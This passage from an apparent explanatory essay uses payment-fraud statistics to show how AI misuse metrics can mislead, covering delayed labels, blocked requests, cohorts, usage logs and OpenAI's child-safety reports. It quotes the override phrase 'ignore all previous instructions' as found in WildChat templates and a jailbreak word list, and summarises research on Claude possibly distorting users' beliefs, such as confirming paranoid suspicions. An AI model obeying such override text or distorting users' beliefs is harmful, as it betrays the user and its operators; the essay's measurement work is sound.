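|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant bank transfers | +118% | +91% | 0.046% | 0.041% |
| Card payments by phone or post | −21% | −7% | 0.271% | 0.322% |
| Cheques | −16% | −16% | 0.069% | 0.069% |

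Fraud on instant transfers rose by €98 million, but the fraud rate fell because people sent more than twice as much money this way as the year before. OSMP had pushed for limits on card payments by phone or post, where fraud fell but the rate rose because honest use shrank faster. An AI company that restricts a risky feature could see the same pattern, with fewer cases of misuse but a higher rate among the remaining users.

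Cheque fraud fell at the same rate as cheque use. In OSMP's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026), the press release for the report, officials attribute the fall partly to better detection of fraudulent deposits. Detection stopped 41% of attempted fraud, but the rate of successful fraud didn't change, so the decline in cheque use is enough to explain the fall.

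OSMP also splits the change in the card fraud rate much as Kitagawa's formula would. Fraud on French cards fell from €53.1 to €47.2 per €100,000 spent. The growing share of internet payments, which are riskier, added €0.8, while the fall in the fraud rate on those payments subtracted €7.7.

A published rate needs enough digits to show a change. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while the rate was stable at around 0.002% of the value of payments (EBA, 2025). Anything from 0.0015% to 0.0025% rounds to that figure, so the rate could rise by half and the published figure would stay the same. Publishing the totals for both fraud and payments would let readers calculate the rate.

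Measuring fraud by value can also give a different picture from counting cases. In France, bank transfers account for 39% of fraud by value but only 4% of fraudulent transactions, while card payments account for 35% by value and over 90% by number. A count of cases is almost entirely a count of card fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade body, lists 3.78 million cases of British card fraud in 2025, up 11%, but losses barely changed at £595 million, and the ratio of fraud to card spending fell by 5%. The average loss per case was £158, down from £410 in 2015. The number of cases alone would not show that criminals were taking smaller sums from more cards.

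### Comparing payments at equal age

A bank often learns of a fraudulent payment only after the cardholder notices it. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working fraud detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. Formal disputes take longer. Manapat said in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about the payment company Stripe, that a cardholder may need two months to notice and dispute a payment. In the talk's example, a model built on December 31 therefore uses no payments made after October.

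Until enough time has passed, a fraudulent payment that nobody has disputed looks the same as an honest one. The most recent months always look too clean. The remedy is to group payments by the month in which people made them, and compare the groups at the same age. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month and draws up this table at the end of June:

| Month of payment | Frauds known after 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
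|---|---|---|---|
| March | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
| April | 550 | 880 | not yet known |
| May | 600 | not yet known | not yet known |

The latest counts are 1,000 for March, 880 for April and 600 for May, which looks like a fall of 40%. After one month of reports, however, the counts for those months were 500, 550 and 600, a rise of 20%. Counts have grown by a factor of 1.6 in the second month and 1.25 in the third, so the bank can project a final total for May of 600 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 1,200. Insurers use the same calculation, called the chain-ladder method, to estimate claims that customers have not yet made.

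This works only if customers keep reporting at the same speed. If the bank began sending a phone alert for every payment in May, customers might report 60% of frauds within a month instead of 50%. The 600 early reports would then imply 1,000 frauds, the same as in March. Waiting another month would help settle the question, because a real rise should bring May's count to about 960.

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate from the confirmed cases is merely out of date if the delay in confirming them depends on neither the model's decision nor the true answer. Fraud doesn't meet this condition, because a complaint can identify a fraud within days, while a bank has to wait weeks before it can treat a payment as honest.

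Some organisations count each case on the date it is confirmed, which avoids later revisions. UK Finance does this, and warns that victims can take years to recognise an investment or romance scam. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% in 2025, to £221.5 million, but many of those scams probably began earlier. UK Finance says the delay alone doesn't explain the rapid rise in this type of fraud.

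An AI company can likewise count misuse by the date of the conversation or the date of the ban. If an investigator finds a scammer's account and flags months of old conversations, a count by ban date shows a surge. A table of conversations flagged within 30, 60 and 90 days would put each one in the month it took place.

### What a blocked payment hides

When a bank blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Statisticians call this selective labels, because the decision to block determines which outcomes anybody sees. In Manapat's account, a model trained at the end of 2013 blocked payments with a risk score above 50 out of 100. A year later, a new model trained in the same way did much worse, mainly because the first model had removed the payments it blocked from the training data. The decline could have been mistaken for fraudsters adapting.

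Blocking payments can also distort a trend. If a company blocks more of them, known fraud falls, even if criminals are trying as hard as before.

Stripe's solution was to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. Manapat explained the method with invented numbers, in which the company releases 5% of high-scoring payments:

| Risk score | Payments | Payments allowed | Frauds among them | Estimated frauds attempted |
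|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 905,000 | 14,000 | 90,000 |

Each released payment stands for 20 high-scoring ones, so 4,000 frauds represent 80,000. The model catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and a fifth of the payments it stops are honest. Chance alone would move the estimate of 80,000 by only about 1,100 in either direction. (Real fraud is much rarer. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at roughly one payment in 1,000.)

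If attempted fraud rises by 20% the next month and the model stops all of the additional attempts, the company would still see 10,000 frauds among the payments with low scores and conclude that nothing had changed. It could see the rise in the released sample, which would contain about 4,900 frauds instead of 4,000.

Releasing payments at random costs money, so Manapat recommended doing it mostly where the model is unsure. A payment that scores 55 might have a 30% chance of release, while one that scores 100 might have a 0.01% chance. The analyst then reweights the released payments the same way Pinterest reweights its sampled items. A risk team can set a budget for the resulting losses, such as $10,000 a month.

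Manapat also described two ways this can go wrong. When Stripe charted its model's performance over a moving 90-day window, the line jumped whenever a heavily weighted payment entered or left the window. A single payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments. A fraudster may also try the same card ten times in a row. Those attempts aren't independent, so the company has to release or block the whole session.

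A cheaper substitute is to record the value of the fraud that banks say they prevented, as UK Finance does. In 2025, losses to unauthorised fraud, in which somebody other than the account holder makes the payment, fell by 5% to £703 million. But prevented fraud rose by 11% to £1.68 billion, so the total value of attempted fraud appears to have risen by about 6%. This estimate relies on the banks' judgement of payments that never went through. If banks mistakenly blocked more honest payments and counted them as prevented fraud, the estimate would rise even if attempts had not.

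### When fraud falls in one channel

Criminals who can no longer use one method may switch to another, which criminologists call displacement. Payment cards are the usual example. Counterfeiters used to copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card, but chips made the copies much less useful. UK Finance attributes the fall in counterfeit fraud since 2008 to chips in Britain and their later spread abroad. Stolen card details still work online, where no machine reads the chip.

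| British card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, cases | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Counterfeit cards, losses | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Remote purchases, cases | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
| Remote purchases, losses | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |

Counterfeit card cases fell by 90,000, while fraud cases involving remote purchases, meaning those made online, by phone or by post, rose by 1.76 million. The rise was almost 20 times the fall, so criminals switching from fake cards to remote purchases can't explain most of it. Losses from remote purchases fell slightly even as cases rose. The figures also start too late to cover the main shift from counterfeit to remote fraud, because Britain adopted chips in the mid-2000s. The later growth in cases has more to do with smaller thefts, and probably with the growth of online shopping.

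A slide in OSMP's *Présentation du rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes French fraud as under control but shifting elsewhere. In 2025, fraud rose by €130 million on bank transfers and fell by €46 million on remote card payments and €43 million on cheques. Even if all the fraud that left cards and cheques had moved to transfers, €41 million of the increase would remain unexplained. Cheque fraud also fell no faster than cheque use.

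Criminals also changed their technique. Since 2020, European rules have required stronger checks on many electronic payments, such as a password plus a code sent to the customer's phone. Criminals now phone people, pretend to be from the bank's fraud department and persuade them to approve the payment. OSMP estimates that this kind of fraud rose by 34% in 2025, to €516 million, and that its share of all payment fraud roughly doubled in four years. The estimate is the sum of fraud on strongly authenticated card payments and on online banking transfers, so it is only a rough measure of how often someone deceived the victim. Fraud on online banking transfers rose by 54%, and its rate rose from 0.0044% to 0.0063%, so growth in payments alone cannot explain the increase.

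Where a safeguard applies can also affect where fraud occurs. EBA found card fraud 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require the stronger checks. Part of this gap is probably due to the type of payment. According to OSMP, 85% of what French cardholders spend outside the area goes on remote payments, which are riskier than payments in a shop.

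Honest customers move between channels too. British losses from internet banking fraud fell by 32% in 2025, while cases in mobile banking apps rose by 21%. UK Finance links both changes to customers using banking websites less and apps more. If only customers move, fraud per user stays the same in each channel. But criminals who move raise the rate in the channel they enter, as the abusers who switched from chat to coding did in the earlier example.

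### Alerts that shape the next alerts

Fraud detection systems learn partly from their own alerts. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes this process and reports tests on more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Each day a model ranks payments by risk. Investigators phone the owners of the riskiest cards and label the payments as genuine or fraudulent. Engineers then use those labels to update the model.

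The investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only cards that the model had already flagged. A new type of fraud that the model scores as safe gets no labels until cardholders complain. What the model learned from old data also becomes less accurate, which researchers call concept drift. This happens partly because honest customers shop differently during holidays and partly because fraudsters invent new attacks.

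Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigators' recent labels and another on the complete but older data, then averaged the two scores. If they had pooled the data, the older labels would have swamped the recent ones. They also tried the standard correction for a biased sample, which gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble ordinary traffic, but it didn't work on the investigators' labels.

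The number of investigators also limits how much of a rise in fraud the confirmed cases can show. In one example, 50 cards are fraudulent, and investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the 50. Their success rate is 40%, and the highest possible was 50%. If 500 cards were fraudulent the next day, the same team could confirm at most 100. Fraud would have risen tenfold, but confirmed cases would be at most 2.5 times the previous day's number, and the higher success rate might look like an improvement in the model. An AI company with a fixed number of reviewers should therefore publish how many cases they examined as well as how many they confirmed.

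Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to count cards rather than payments, because one compromised card can be used for several fraudulent payments and investigators check them all in a single call. The same reasoning favours charting the number of flagged accounts alongside the number of flags.

### Police records and victim surveys

Crime statisticians have two main sources of data. Police records cover the offences that people report and officers write down. In victim surveys, a random sample of people describe crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police.

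Police figures and victim surveys can move in opposite directions after a change in recording. Suppose there are 1,000 assaults in a year. Victims report 600 of them, and the police record 60% of the reports, or 360. The next year there are 900 assaults and 540 reports, but new rules lead the police to record 80% of reports, or 432. Recorded assaults rise by 20%, while the survey correctly shows a fall of 10%. Something similar happened in England and Wales after 2002, when police forces adopted a common standard that made them record more of what victims told them. Recorded violence rose sharply, but the national victim survey showed no matching increase.

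Ban and report counts resemble police records because they depend on what the company looks for and what it records. A random sample of conversations, labelled separately from enforcement, serves the same purpose as a crime survey. If the counts rise after a policy change but the rate of misuse in the sample doesn't, the policy change is the more likely cause.

Two sources can also disagree because they measure different things. OSMP warns against directly comparing its figures with the French interior ministry's. The ministry counts victims who file complaints, and includes investment scams, ransomware and fake online sales. OSMP counts fraudulent transactions reported by payment companies. One victim can have several fraudulent transactions, and many victims never go to the police.

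Victim surveys work for burglary and assault, but not for drug possession, where nobody involved regards themselves as a victim. Recorded drug offences, meanwhile, rise when the police search more people. Much chatbot misuse is more like drug possession than burglary, so victim surveys would be a poor way to measure it.

### Misuse without a complaint

Cardholders check their statements and report fraud to get their money back, but victims of malware rarely know that a chatbot helped to write it. Comparing counts at equal age is therefore less reliable for AI misuse than for card fraud. A bank's count eventually approaches the true amount of fraud because victims keep reporting it, while an AI company's count approaches only what its own detectors and investigators can find, however long it waits. The loop between alerts and training is also harder to break, because the company receives few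 complaints about misuse that the detection model missed.

Some AI misuse is closer to fraud because victims can notice the harm and report it. People lose money to AI-written scams, and they sometimes discover fake sexual images of themselves. The company still needs a way to connect the complaint with a conversation on its service.

Misuse also has no natural equivalent of euros lost. A company can instead give each case a severity score under written rules and publish totals by severity. Scoring requires judgement, so reviewers should rescore a fixed set of old cases every year to check that their standards haven't changed.

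Of these practices, random release transfers worst to AI misuse. Stripe could cap its deliberate losses, and a bank can refund a cardholder, but the harm from a chemical attack can't be undone, so no company should answer 5% of requests for help with one to measure demand. A small trial might be defensible for spam or fake product reviews.

Refused requests are easier to check than blocked payments. A bank needs the cardholder to say whether a payment was genuine, but an AI company already has the text of the request. If it refuses 100,000 requests, experts can label a random 5,000 of them without answering any. If 4,000 are misuse, the estimated total is again 80,000, with the same margin for chance. The experts will sometimes misjudge what a user intended, and they can't see what the person would have done with an answer. The company can also have them label a random sample of the requests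 that the chatbot answered, to estimate how much misuse it failed to refuse.

A company can also run a new classifier silently, recording its flags without acting on them, while the old safeguards stay in place. This lets staff check what the classifier would block before they let it affect users. To measure how much misuse a detector misses, staff can send it known examples from test accounts. If it catches 240 of 300, its sensitivity to those examples is 80%, give or take about 5 percentage points. The test reveals little about how well the detector catches techniques that the staff haven't thought of.

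Two detectors that work differently can give a rough estimate of the misuse both have missed. Suppose one finds 100 abusive accounts, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second detector found 40% of the first one's accounts, so if the two work independently, it probably found about 40% of all abusive accounts. That puts the total at 80 / 0.4 = 200, of which 60 are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if both detectors miss the same well-disguised accounts, which is likely when a company has built both from the same AI model.

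## What logs of real AI use show about drift

Researchers have only recently begun to track individual chatbot users over time, and they have mostly studied ordinary tasks rather than misuse. Their results still matter for misuse figures because they show how much a service's traffic can change while its existing users behave much as before.

### Newcomers at Bing Copilot

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 2024 conversations with Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot. They wanted each user's history from the beginning, but the logs didn't mark first conversations. So they dropped everyone who had used Copilot between January and March, and treated people who first appeared between April and September as new.

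Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples from what remained. One contained about 1,000 random conversations from each day, 175,061 in all, and showed how the traffic as a whole changed. The other contained every conversation of 11,905 users. Most people use a chatbot on only a few days, so a random sample of users would have included few heavy ones. To include more, they picked about 250 people who had been active on one day, 250 on two, and so on up to 50 days or more.

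A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation. The purposes shifted a long way in six months.

| Purpose | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Writing or editing text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed little over time, which suggests that the shift in overall traffic did not come mainly from people learning to use Copilot for harder things. They split each person's active days into four quarters and compared the first with the last. Users' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, judging by sentence length, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most. The corresponding changes in overall traffic were about three times as large. The number of messages per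 conversation fell among moderately active users, while the overall average rose.

The difference between April's and September's traffic came mainly from newcomers. Hicke and Tomlinson took people who had been active on only one to four days, and so had little time to change, and grouped them by when they first appeared. Later arrivals differed from earlier ones in the same ways that September's traffic differed from April's. A decomposition by sign-up period would have attributed most of the change to a different mix of users.

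Light and heavy users differed about ten times as much as individual users changed over time, and they already differed in their first conversations. A promotion that attracts heavy users could therefore change the traffic considerably even if nobody's habits changed.

Hicke and Tomlinson measured tasks rather than misuse, and the closest of their 30 subject labels to a misuse category is adult content, which made up 0.6% of light users' conversations and about 0.2% of heavy users'. Averages are also a poor measure of rare behaviour. If a dozen of the 12,000 users had turned to fraud, none of the figures above would have changed noticeably. People who misuse a chatbot may also change their habits more than others do, because refusals and bans give them a reason to. And since Microsoft recognised users by their logins and cookies, someone who deleted their cookies could be counted as a new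 user. The study is a good reason to look at new users first when a misuse metric rises, but it can't show that they caused the rise.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, when visitors to a public demo and a testing site called Chatbot Arena tried out 25 language models. A single OpenAI classifier had scored every message. The share of conversations in which it flagged the user for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% to 7.21%, depending on the model.

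The models might have provoked this, so Zeng and colleagues looked separately at each user's first message, written before the model had answered. After they removed repeated openings, the flag rate for first messages still varied about 15-fold between models, compared with about 7-fold for later messages. Most of the variation therefore came from who chose each model or what people had planned to ask it, though the researchers couldn't separate the two. They compared models rather than changes over time, but a company's flag rate could rise in the same way if it released a model with looser safeguards and attracted different users.

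### Automated traffic in WildChat

Microsoft can't publish the Copilot logs, so Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat. That project gave people free access to OpenAI's models through the website Hugging Face in return for sharing their conversations. Near the end of the period the data covers, the daily numbers of conversations and apparent users rose sharply.

Much of the surge came from software sending the same instructions repeatedly. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation *templated* if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, accounting for 39% of the dataset. The most common appeared 200,698 times and told the model to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for an online game. Other templates were for sorting job advertisements, labelling financial terms or translating recipes. Nine of the ten most common templates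 arrived in intense bursts after September 2024, and Hicke and Tomlinson left that period out of their main analysis.

Traffic like this could badly distort a misuse metric. Three of the ten most common templates contain the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which Zeng and colleagues' word list includes as a sign of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safeguards). In these templates, the phrase introduces requests to summarise job advertisements or describe films. A detector that searched for it would flag 72,825 of these conversations, or 2.3% of the dataset, falsely indicating a wave of jailbreaks. A burst of automated traffic that sets off no detector would lower the flag rate instead, halving it if the number of conversations doubled.

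Counting users instead of conversations doesn't solve the problem. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their IP address, and the number of addresses also rose sharply during the spikes. A smaller share of conversations came from addresses that had appeared before, so a chart of users would show a surge in new users. Removing the templated conversations cut the spikes by more than half but left the numbers unusually high, probably because some automated requests vary in their first 500 characters.

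Cleaning the data can also remove evidence of misuse. To exclude shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses with more than 161 conversations, as well as those linked to more than three countries, states or languages. This removed only 0.2% of the addresses but about a fifth of the conversations. The filter was sensible for a study of individual habits, but in a study of misuse it could remove a spammer who sends thousands of requests. A company would do better to track automated traffic separately and to chart the number of distinct flagged prompts alongside the number of flags. In Zeng and colleagues' data, 6,403 jailbreak flags came from only 2,199 different texts.

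Even before the bursts, WildChat's users were unusual, and as a group they most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Programming made up 14.5% of conversations among WildChat's light users, compared with 5.1% among Copilot's. Information gathering became less common in WildChat but more common in Copilot. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a public dataset shows how use drifts on a commercial chatbot.

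### A year of rated Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* reports something closer to a safety metric. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm someone's suspicion that relatives and intelligence agencies are stalking them, call a partner toxic, or write romantic messages that the user sends word for word. Like a misuse team, the researchers had to explain a rising rate from observational data. But they weren't studying misuse in the usual sense, and the first step of their analysis removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

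Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Their sample of 563,612 conversations included about 42,857 from each month between October 2024 and October 2025 and a smaller number from November. One Claude model screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test against human labels, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of the human's.

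Moderate and severe signs of distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though the rates stayed below 10%. Signs that the user was distressed or otherwise vulnerable also increased, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations by November. Cases where a user seemed to have adopted a false belief rose to about 1% in August and then fell partway back.

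A shift from software towards riskier subjects explains only part of the increase, because rates also rose within the six riskiest subjects, which include mental health and personal relationships.

The sharp increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers doubted that the release alone was responsible, because the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at once. But a release could also cause a gradual rise. Some people may have taken months to switch models, and the researchers note that a release can gradually change who uses Claude, who rates it and how people behave. Replaying the same prompts on the old and new models would show how much of the rise came directly from changes in the models' answers.

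The rise in vulnerability suggested that the users themselves might have changed. The researchers could not choose between three explanations:

- People were more vulnerable than before. The researchers thought this unlikely, because they saw no reason for vulnerability in the population to follow a clear trend.
- People were as vulnerable as before but had become more comfortable telling Claude about it.
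- More vulnerable people were rating conversations, or people were rating different kinds of conversations.

In the first two cases, users' behavior has really changed, while in the third the rise could come entirely from the sample. The researchers concluded that the rise probably had several causes and did not attribute it to any one of them.

### What the fixed classifier settles

The same models graded every month with the same instructions, so a detector upgrade, a new policy, a larger review team or a cleared backlog can't explain the rise. That is a considerable advantage over most published misuse figures, where all of these can change between reports.

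The grader's error rates, like those of any frozen classifier, could still have changed as the text changed. If newer Claude models wrote more emphatically, the grader might have marked harmless encouragement as distortion more often. Human labels from both ends of the year would test this. Conversation length also matters because the grader read everything up to the rated message, and many of the severe cases ran to dozens of exchanges. If people began having longer conversations, more of them would contain a worrying passage even if the rate per message stayed the same. Measuring the rate per thousand messages would test for this effect.

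The ratings are a bigger problem. One way they could produce a false trend, as the researchers point out, is that people complain less about basic failures as models improve. Suppose a service has a million conversations a month, 10,000 of them risky, and nothing about their use changes:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations that users rate | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Other conversations that users rate | 19,800 (2%) | 9,900 (1%) |
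| Risky share of rated conversations | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The measured rate nearly doubles because users stopped complaining about bad code. The same thing can happen within a single subject, so the rise within risky subjects doesn't rule out this explanation.

The share of Claude's ratings that were thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Conversations with signs of distortion also got a thumbs up more often than average, so this shift could raise the measured rate of risky conversations, but on its own the effect would be small. Even if 90% of risky conversations got a thumbs up, against 80% of all conversations, the measured rate would rise by only about a twentieth, for example from 4.0% to 4.2%. A change in which satisfied users left a rating could have a much larger effect, and it would not be visible in these percentages.

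The researchers also compared each subject's monthly popularity with its rate of distortion. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that people prefer risky conversations, because any two figures that both climb steadily for a year will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. The researchers list several other possible explanations.

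Posts about ChatGPT suggest that more than Claude's rating button was involved. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to increase around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the jump in the Claude data. However, the method allowed trends to change only on the dates of twelve major releases, so it would have linked any change around that time to a release. People also post about what they find remarkable, so the posts are not a representative sample of how they use ChatGPT.

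### Cohorts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Usage studies from AI companies confirm that the mix of users and tasks can change quickly. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use, because work messages increased more slowly. A misuse rate calculated over all messages could therefore have fallen without any change in how people used ChatGPT at work.

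Some of the growth in ChatGPT use came from new users and some from existing ones. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same research, says that cohorts become more active over time as models improve and people discover new uses. TechSpot instead emphasized that much of the recent growth came from new sign-ups, while long-standing users often sent about the same number of messages for long periods, until a new feature or upgrade. The two accounts are compatible because a cohort's activity can grow over time through occasional jumps.

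OpenAI's more recent *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows accounts from the day they opened. Users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at first. If misuse stays at the same share of messages, misuse per user also rises by 50%. A company that reports misuse per account should therefore compare accounts of the same age, as banks do with payments.

The same users had also tried twice as many kinds of tasks after six months, whereas in the Copilot study the variety of each person's tasks and subjects shrank by 10% to 30%. OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a number that can't go down, while Hicke and Tomlinson counted the kinds that came up in each quarter of a person's active days. The two findings can both be true if people try many kinds of tasks and then settle on a few. A cumulative count of misuse would make every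 cohort look worse with age, because an account that has broken the rules once stays in the total.

OpenAI left banned users out of this analysis. That makes sense for a study of ordinary adoption, but it removes many of the people a misuse study would most need to follow.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared newer and longer-standing users in a single week of February 2026. Among people who had signed up a year earlier, 38% of conversations were about personal matters, against 44% among the newest users. Conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had joined at least six months before. The gap fell to about 3 points when comparing people doing the same tasks, and was about 4 points after also allowing for country, model and type of use.

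Anthropic treats learning through practice as only one possible explanation for this, and names two problems with the comparison. In a single week's data, everyone with a year's experience also joined a year earlier, when Claude attracted a more technical crowd. People who found Claude useless have also left, so they don't appear in the data. A misuse team that compared old and new accounts in this way would have a further problem, because it has already banned the worst of the old accounts. New accounts would look more abusive even if each cohort had started out the same.

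The report also shows two kinds of drift at once. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays in some countries, and says a rise in sign-ups from about February brought in more casual users. The holiday effect should reverse when term starts, but the new users may stay.

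Changes in method can make reports harder to compare, even in a regular series like this one. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled at a higher rate, added a classifier for Claude's output and changed how it broke down the results.

### What it would take to follow users

Linking each user's conversations over time would resolve much of what the Claude study left open. Anthropic could check whether people who were already using Claude in early 2025 had higher rates that summer than before. If they did, either those users or Claude's answers had changed. If their rates stayed flat while newcomers had higher ones, the mix of users was the main cause. Comparing each person's rated and unrated conversations would also show whether rating habits had shifted. Linked data still couldn't show whether people had become more vulnerable or only more open about it, but a survey might.

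Even complete histories leave one ambiguity, which demographers call the age-period-cohort problem. A flag rate can change with a user's experience, with the calendar, or from one cohort to the next:

flag rate = a × (months since sign-up) + b × (calendar month) + c × (sign-up month) + a constant

Let a, b and c be the monthly changes in the flag rate due to time since sign-up, calendar month and sign-up month. The calendar month is always the sign-up month plus the months since sign-up, so we can estimate only the sums a + b and b + c. Suppose every cohort's rate rises by 2 flags per 10,000 conversations each month, and each new cohort starts at the same rate as the last. Experience may be making people's behavior worse (a = 2, b = c = 0), or everyone's behavior may be getting worse each calendar month while each new cohort is slightly better behaved than the last (a = 0, b = 2, c = −2).

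Sudden changes are easier to interpret. If the rate jumps in June for every cohort, old or new, something that happened in June caused it. In the Copilot data, individuals changed little while successive cohorts differed a lot. The simplest explanation is that the newcomers were different, because otherwise the effects of experience and the calendar would have had to cancel almost exactly.

The company also has to choose which accounts to follow before it knows who will misuse the service. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) enrolled people after they ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on any one day, and warns that this may bias its later observations. People chosen for an extreme day tend to be less extreme afterwards. A company that starts following accounts at their first flag would probably see flags decline, and might credit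 its warnings for the drop. Enrolling a random sample of accounts at sign-up avoids this bias.

Such a panel has to be large. If one user in 10,000 misuses the service, a panel the size of the Copilot study would contain about one such person, and a panel of a million would contain about 100. To study those 100, the company would have to keep long histories on nearly a million people who had not misused the service.

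The Copilot study shows how to reduce the intrusion on users' privacy. Filters removed phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details before the researchers received the data. After a language model labelled the conversations, the researchers analysed only the labels and measurements, and they published only averages over more than 200 users. A misuse team could similarly keep one row per account per month, with the number of conversations and flags in each category, and delete the text on the usual schedule.

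These rows would still be sensitive. A record that an account was flagged for self-harm or child abuse could do serious damage if it leaked or a court demanded it, and some of those flags would be false. Without the text, the company couldn't rescore old conversations when it replaced its classifier. A rule against publishing figures on fewer than 200 users would also hide many of the rarest and most serious kinds of misuse.

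The company would also have to match phone numbers, payment details or devices to recognise banned users who return through new accounts, which is more intrusive than counting flags. Tracking organisations instead of individuals is less intrusive. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) tracks ChatGPT's business customers week by week from the date they adopted it, and counts a week without activity as zero instead of dropping it. Such data could show whether misuse came from new or existing customers, but not whether an organisation's staff had changed.

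The Claude researchers also graded 1.5 million conversations sampled at random from a week in December 2025, whether or not users had rated them. If Anthropic repeated this every month and kept only the monthly totals, it could check whether the rise in rated conversations also occurred in ordinary ones, without keeping a history of any user.

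## Child-safety reports: a count that rose eighty-fold

Outsiders can't follow a company's users or sample their conversations, so for child sexual abuse they rely mostly on the number of reports each company sends to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such tips. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597.

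### What a report contains

American companies must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it, but the law doesn't require them to look for it, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of 15 technology firms' disclosures. So a company that searches harder files more reports than a careless one with similar users.

OpenAI searches for abuse material using both fingerprint matching, which finds known material, and a classifier that looks for material nobody has catalogued yet, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). OpenAI reports requests as well as uploads, so a report can concern an image that ChatGPT refused to make or a real photograph that someone uploaded and asked ChatGPT to describe.

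A report may include details of the user, the victim and the files. OpenAI also publishes the number of *items*, meaning pieces of content such as images and videos, and explains why the two numbers differ. One report can hold several items. The same item can lead to several reports if it turns up in different accounts, and staff send supplemental reports when they learn more about a serious case. Suppose three things happen in one week:

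| Event | Reports | Items |
|---|---|---|
| A user uploads five images, and OpenAI reports them together | 1 | 5 |
| Another image turns up in three other accounts | 3 | 3 |
| Staff send more information about the first user, with no new files | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |

These five reports and eight items involve four accounts and six different images. Duplicates are common in the national data too. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which covers all companies, not just AI developers, about half of the 29.4 million reported images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos were unique.

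### From 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's items rose much less than its reports.

| First half of | Reports | Items | Items per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025, reports rose 79-fold and items 23-fold. At the 2024 rate of 3.4 items per report, the 74,559 items of 2025 would have filled about 21,700 reports instead of 75,027. OpenAI gives no reason for the drop in items per report in its notes to the figures. Staff may have started filing a report for each detection rather than for each user, or more of the users they caught may have uploaded a single image.

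The number of users also grew. In August 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. Dividing by four leaves a rise of about 20-fold in reports per user and 6-fold in items per user. The increase in items per user is the better starting point because it depends less on how OpenAI bundles files into reports.

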